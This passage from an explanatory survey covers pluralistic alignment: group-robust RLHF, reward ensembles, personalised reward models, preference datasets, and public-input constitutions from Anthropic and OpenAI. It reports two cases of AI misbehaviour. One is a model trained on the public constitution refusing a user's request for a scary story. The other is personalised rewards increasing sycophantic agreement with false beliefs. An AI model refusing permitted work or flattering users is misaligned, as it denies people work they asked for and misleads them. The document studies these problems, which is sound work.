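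MaxMin-RLHF also has more difficulty when the groups differ in size. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the population. The method learns the minority's reward only from the minority's own comparisons, so the group it is meant to protect gets the least accurate reward model.

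Mukherjee and colleagues address this by learning a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons. Each group's own data then only has to determine how much weight the group gives to each trait. The method raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF in tests on film reviews, mathematics and dialogue. Their analysis assumes the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to.

Cost is another concern. *MPO* (2025) warns that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives can make policy training unstable.

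### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit an ensemble without using groups. The ensemble is a small set of reward models with weights that add up to one. It is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response.

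Two weighted reward models can reproduce the colour voters' vote shares for all three pairs, which no single Bradley–Terry reward can do. One ranks red over green over blue and has a weight of 0.4. The other ranks blue over red over green and has a weight of 0.6. Three equally weighted models can reproduce a Condorcet cycle.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. One way to build it is to draw k people at random and give each one's true reward function equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers A to B, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k. This is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people the typical error is no more than 10 percentage points, however large the population.

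The developer doesn't know anyone's true reward function, so in practice they build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model to predict vote shares and each later model to predict the remaining error, then readjust all the weights. This requires several people's judgments on each pair and a record of how the votes split.

The researchers trained ensembles of eight models on each of four datasets. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward, and the gains levelled off at around six. But the single reward was easy to beat because it had to assign every pair entirely to one side. For the colour voters, this gives it an average squared error of at least 0.107, compared with about 0.03 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which predicts probabilities. The experiment shows that small ensembles can capture disagreement, but not that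 they predict vote shares better than a standard reward model.

A developer with an ensemble of reward models can train one policy per model. The chatbot can then show the policies' answers side by side, merge them into one answer, let the user pick a policy, or choose a policy at random for each request. Choosing at random varies the output across many requests, but an individual user may still get an answer suited to someone else's preferences.

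The models in an ensemble needn't correspond to real groups, because different populations can produce the same vote shares. An ensemble could also include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people are divided. The theorem guarantees that outliers make up no more than half of the ensemble only if an outlier is defined as a model that disagrees with people at least three times as often as the best model does. In HelpSteer2, the average majority is 74%, so even the best model disagrees with a random annotator at least 26% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree at least 78% of the time, which is impossible because no model can disagree more than 74% of the time.

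### Locating one person from a few answers

A personal reward model predicts what one user will prefer. Few users will answer enough questions to train a whole network, so these methods train most of the model on everyone's answers and fit only a few parameters to each user's.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give each response several basis scores, which all users share. A user's reward is a weighted average of these scores:

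reward for user i = wᵢ₁ · R₁(y) + wᵢ₂ · R₂(y) + …

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The developer first fits the basis scores and the existing users' weights together. For a new user, the developer keeps the basis scores fixed and fits only the weights, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose there are two basis scores, one for brevity and one for detail. In each comparison, the shorter response scores 2 points higher on brevity and 2 points lower on detail. A user who puts weight w on brevity then picks the shorter response with probability σ(4w − 2). If every value of w is equally likely beforehand, the user's answers narrow it down as follows:

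| Comparisons | Times the user chose the shorter response | Chance that the user weights brevity more than detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72% |
| 5 | 4 | 90% |
| 20 | 16 | 99.7% |

Five answers show fairly well which way the user leans but not how strongly, since w could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 1. The questions also have to be informative. The user's choice between two responses with the same brevity score and the same detail score would reveal nothing about w.

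Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaces these weights with a more flexible description. A network called an encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. The reward model then scores each response using both the text and z. Training maximises

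average log-probability of the user's choices given z − KL(distribution of z ‖ prior)

The first term makes z useful for predicting choices. The second keeps the distribution of z close to a shared starting distribution, the prior, unless the user's answers justify moving away. The encoder's output also includes uncertainty, so the system can pick the questions that would reveal most about the user. Poddar and colleagues report that the method predicts rewards for users with different preferences 10–25% better than earlier methods.

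Encoders can fail when each user supplies very little data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) combine an encoder with shared basis scores. Each comparison produces an estimate of the user's tastes. The method combines these estimates, counting the more certain ones more heavily, and gives the most weight to the basis scores closest to the result. It needs no fitting for a new user, because one pass through the encoder produces the weights.

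During training, the method also makes less confident predictions when a user's basis scores conflict. If μ is the weighted average of the score gaps and v is their variance, the predicted chance of preferring the first response is

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

where π is the number 3.14, not a policy. Suppose a user has equal weights on two basis scores, and the gaps between two responses are 3 and −1. Then μ is 1 and v is 4, so the prediction falls from 73% to 65%. However, v measures conflict between the basis scores and not doubt about the weights. The method would be just as cautious about a user who had answered hundreds of questions and was known to value brevity and detail equally.

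Lee and colleagues found that their method predicted held-out choices better than a standard Bradley–Terry model and four earlier personal methods, including *LoRe* and variational preference learning. This held on all three of their benchmarks, for both existing and new users.

The developer doesn't need to train a separate chatbot for every user. Bose and colleagues note that existing methods can train one language model per basis score and combine the models using the user's weights. A chatbot can also generate several responses and pick the one the user's reward model scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a reason to leave the weighting until the end. It shows that when λ is small, a policy trained on one set of weights does worse for a user with different weights than a system that applies the user's own weights at the end.

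### The data behind personal rewards

PRISM is the main source of real people's preferences in this research. It covers about 1,500 people, but Lee and colleagues count an average of only 5.7 conversations per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept 1,287 of these people for its tests and put half of each person's conversations in the test set, which left about three per person to learn from.

PRISM was also not designed to compare people directly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that PRISM's participants don't share prompts. If one person prefers long answers about history and another prefers short answers about cooking, their tastes may differ, or the topics may call for different lengths.

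Other datasets have the opposite limitations:

| Dataset | Who judges | Amount of data | Average majority on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People, about 4 per pair | 9,413 pairs | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | People, about 3.5 per pair | 21,000 pairs | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People, about 7.6 per pair | 3,217 pairs | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models per pair | 263,256 pairs | 76% |

These figures are from Halpern and colleagues, who used only pairs with several judgments. The full Reddit summarisation data includes 40 people who each labelled about 3,750 pairs on average, according to *One Adapts to Any*. That many pairs is plenty for learning one person's taste in summaries, but 40 people are too few to represent a chatbot's users. PersonalLLM has the most data, but it uses reward models in place of people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also relied partly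 on simulation, using a language model to simulate 84 users with two assigned traits each.

Reward models may have limited room to improve on real data. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a fine-tuned reward model scored about 63% on PRISM. If PRISM's participants are about as consistent as the ten people in the repeated-comparison study described earlier, even a perfect model of each person would predict only about 80% of their choices.

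Better predictions also don't guarantee better chatbots. Bose and colleagues note that researchers can't ask the people in an existing dataset to judge newly generated answers. Researchers usually use an AI judge instead, which may favour the majority's tastes if it was trained on pooled preferences.

### Groups, privacy and echo chambers

Group methods require someone to decide which groups count. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Ensembles and personal weights avoid this problem, as do the sets of reward functions that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues learn without group labels. But a developer who wants to check that low-income students aren't doing badly still has to know which students are low-income.

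Personal rewards also raise privacy concerns. Stanford's textbook chapter draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows as people in that setting expect. The relevant factors are who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind it is, and what rules govern its later use. A student might tell a college-advice chatbot about their family's income to get better advice. Passing this to an advertiser would violate the student's privacy even if the terms of service allowed it. Storing only a few weights reduces the amount of data but not necessarily its sensitivity, since a high weight on answers about financial aid could reveal the same information about the family.

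A personal reward can also reinforce a user's existing views. In the earlier sycophancy example, where the agreeing response was chosen 60% of the time, training with λ = 1 raised agreement with a false belief from 20% to 27%. With a personal reward fitted to a user who chose the agreeing response 90% of the time, agreement would rise to 69%. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because it limits how closely a chatbot can adapt to each user. A developer could also personalise only style and keep a shared reward for accuracy, although style and accuracy are hard to separate when a user asks for a political argument.

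Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, uses similar mathematics for the opposite purpose. As Stanford's chapter explains, the system models each rating as the note's general quality plus how well the note fits the rater's ideology, with some smaller adjustments. It then selects notes by quality alone. Suppose raters fall on two political sides, with 70% on one. One note appeals to 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, while another appeals to 60% of each. The first has more support overall, 66% compared with 60%. But once the model removes the effect of ideology, the first note's quality is 50% and the second's is 60%, so the system ranks the second higher. A chatbot developer could use the same approach to find answers that appeal to people who usually disagree.

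Personalisation cannot satisfy preferences about what other people see, as discussed under Sen's theorem. Comparisons don't separate these preferences from personal taste. An annotator who rejects a response that reveals someone's home address may mean "I don't want this answer" or "nobody should get this answer", and both are recorded as the same choice. A personal reward model treats that choice as a fact about the annotator, so a system trained with such models would still give the address to a user who wanted it. To prevent this, the developer has to decide which rules apply to everyone before personalising the rest, and people will disagree about those rules too.

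## Whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are evidence of what people value and shouldn't be the target of training. In their example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. A good aggregation rule would measure that enjoyment accurately, but it wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should write the stories, because the developer never asked about the law or the authors.

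### Four assumptions and the objections to them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that most alignment methods rely on at least two of these assumptions:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
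- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They object to the first mainly because a preference shows which option someone ranks higher but not why. People construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, so a model that learns only the ranking may extend it to new cases in ways those people would reject.

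Some values may also have no common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom, and find neither option better. This isn't indifference. If the two options were worth the same to them, an extra $100 a year in the richer country would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a single number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are tied. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or checking homework, where people readily trade one value against another.

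They dispute the second assumption by arguing that rational agents needn't maximise expected utility. Expected utility theory also covers only how agents should satisfy their preferences, not which preferences are acceptable.

The third assumption is hard to defend because preferences change. People who live under oppression may learn to want less. A system that aims to satisfy someone's current preferences may also change what they want. A developer could aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but that doesn't help when someone's values change without any new information.

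Part of the case against the fourth assumption concerns a single powerful AI system that plans for all of humanity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the planning would be computationally intractable and that no developer has an incentive to build such a system. These points have little bearing on a chatbot's reward model, but their point about judgments of harm is more relevant. If most annotators don't recognise some form of discrimination, pooling their answers trains the model to overlook it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest recruiting the people most affected by the harm, or giving a veto to some people, such as the copyright holders in the opening example.

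### Norms for a role

Annotators often judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains models towards norms, even though developers describe it as learning preferences. They want developers to make this explicit and choose norms to suit each system's social role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should admit when it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others.

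The people a system affects would negotiate these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a demanding standard from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which the norms must be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

On a common reading of Scanlon, we compare people's objections one person at a time instead of summing them. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot should therefore mention the grant, because each low-income student gains 20 units of utility and each of the others loses 1. With the earlier figures, mentioning the grant also raises average utility. If only one student in a thousand had a low income, mentioning it would lower average utility by about 0.98, but the chatbot should still mention it under Scanlon's test.

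Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach needs no single scale for ranking all consequences, which they count as an advantage. But someone applying the test still has to judge that the low-income student has more at stake, and comparisons of responses don't reveal that.

People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that groups can run separate systems when those systems have little effect on anyone else. When the effects are serious, they expect people to negotiate at least minimal safety standards. Hypothetical agreement isn't very reassuring, because the developer has to guess what people would accept and may guess in its own favour.

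### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common training targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many settings and affects several parties, and that neither comes with the right kind of justification, one addressed to the people the system affects. On their account, developers should align AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process.

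*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses principles that set out which claims each party can make. In the earlier example of a response that reveals someone's home address, that person has a claim to privacy even if they never used the chatbot or supplied a comparison. A chatbot could therefore satisfy all its users and still treat someone unfairly.

One way to look for fair principles is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose them without knowing what position they will hold in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* also argues that focusing on principles is practical because the public can understand and evaluate them more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

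People can also disagree about which process is fair. Giving everyone one vote treats people equally, while giving more votes to those with the most at stake may protect them better. Choosing between these processes means choosing an aggregation rule.

### The case for preferences

Developers can observe preferences and check a reward model against choices that weren't used to train it. The only comparable way to check a model of the ideal assistant is to ask people what they think of its behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest training assistants on human judgments of what good assistance looks like.

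Relying on preferences also respects people's judgment. Some choices reflect poor information or low expectations, but a developer that overrides them needs some authority to do so and could easily mistake its own values for the users' real interests.

Preferences are also hard to avoid when choosing norms. People disagree about which norms a chatbot should follow, and a person's ranking of possible norms is a preference in the broad sense. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of constitutions as much as to rankings of responses. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as relevant evidence but not as the final standard. The remaining dispute is over which questions to ask people and how much authority to give their answers.

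### A constitution from public votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried asking people about principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after about 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

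Software then split the participants into two groups based on their votes, with about 65% in one and 35% in the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second that agreed. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. The table shows the rule applied to three hypothetical statements.

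| Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 92% | 100% | 95% | 0.92 | Yes |

A statement needed at least 72.3% support in both groups, so the smaller group had a veto. This is much stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the cut-off protects only the groups that the software finds. The 5% who withheld agreement in the last row could all belong to one religious minority within the larger group, and the statement would still pass.

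The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers used Constitutional AI to train a model on these principles. In this method, a language model does part of the annotators' work by choosing between two responses according to a written principle, and the developer trains on those choices. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

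| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent on all four tests, although the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. A gap of 22 Elo points means people would pick the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

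The public model's answers to opinion polls were also 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans in every political group the researchers compared them with. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants seem to have wanted an impartial chatbot more than one that shared their views. If they had compared political answers instead, they might have rewarded agreement, so it can matter whether a developer asks people about principles or responses.

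None of these tests directly measured how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI instead asked people about responses and inferred principles from their answers. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices.

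A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The average doesn't show whether everyone disagreed occasionally or a minority disagreed most of the time. OpenAI warns that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

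OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted the chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. Unlike Huang and colleagues, it didn't train models on the old and new rules and compare them in this study.

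OpenAI said in August 2025 that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. Both statements predate the October 2026 version, so neither shows whether public input shaped it.

### Who takes part and what they can choose

Huang and colleagues invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, after pilot studies without this filter produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of it is a much weaker requirement. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. Both projects therefore left out people whom chatbots may affect, including many who don't use them.

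A more representative sample wouldn't fully solve this. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members among 1,000 participants, however much it had at stake. Recruiting more of the people most affected, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, would give them more influence, but the developer would first have to decide who they are.

The researchers also shaped what people could choose. OpenAI selected the prompts, and Huang and colleagues removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because their chatbot had no way to do so. An agent with email access could follow that rule, so researchers would need to reconsider the removal for newer systems.

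The cut-off also removed some of the most contested questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution left out both because neither had enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues present the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground. Some of that agreement may come from statements so general that few people would object, such as the one that became "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

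### When principles conflict

The public constitution favours responses that are "as helpful to the user as possible" and "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which has no rule against being scary, wrote the story. Many people who voted against a scary chatbot might still have wanted it to write a ghost story on request.

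Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. Constitutional AI normally draws a principle at random for each comparison, so principles act much like the voters discussed earlier, and repeating an idea gives it more weight. Anthropic's constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates in the public version to avoid giving any idea extra weight by accident, but this gave a trivial principle the same weight as a vital one.

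Human annotators face the same conflicts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares them to judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases, and argues that annotators' decisions get far too little scrutiny. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of preference data. A developer could ask the public to settle these cases one by one, but that would mean going back to collecting comparisons of responses.

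### Who has the last word

Participants in Huang and colleagues' study voted on statements that the researchers later merged and reworded. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with participants, and says it is less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-level rules. It has a reasonable argument for keeping some control, because people who rank individual answers about politics aren't considering whether a rule allowing the answers they prefer would also allow mass manipulation. But a company could use the same argument to reject any public proposal it disliked.

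*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes limiting this power after a system's release. Developers would have wide freedom over the initial design, but they could not impose a new design on existing users merely because they had changed their minds about how people should use it. They would also have to record their reasons for major changes and give users a realistic way to leave.

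*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes focusing less on involving people in training and more on holding AI systems accountable to those they affect. It gives the example of unelected public health officials. People have reason to accept these officials' decisions because democratic institutions oversee them and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. OpenAI has released its participants' data and explained some of its decisions, which makes those decisions easier to challenge. But the process OpenAI describes ends with internal review and gives no outside body the power to overrule the company.
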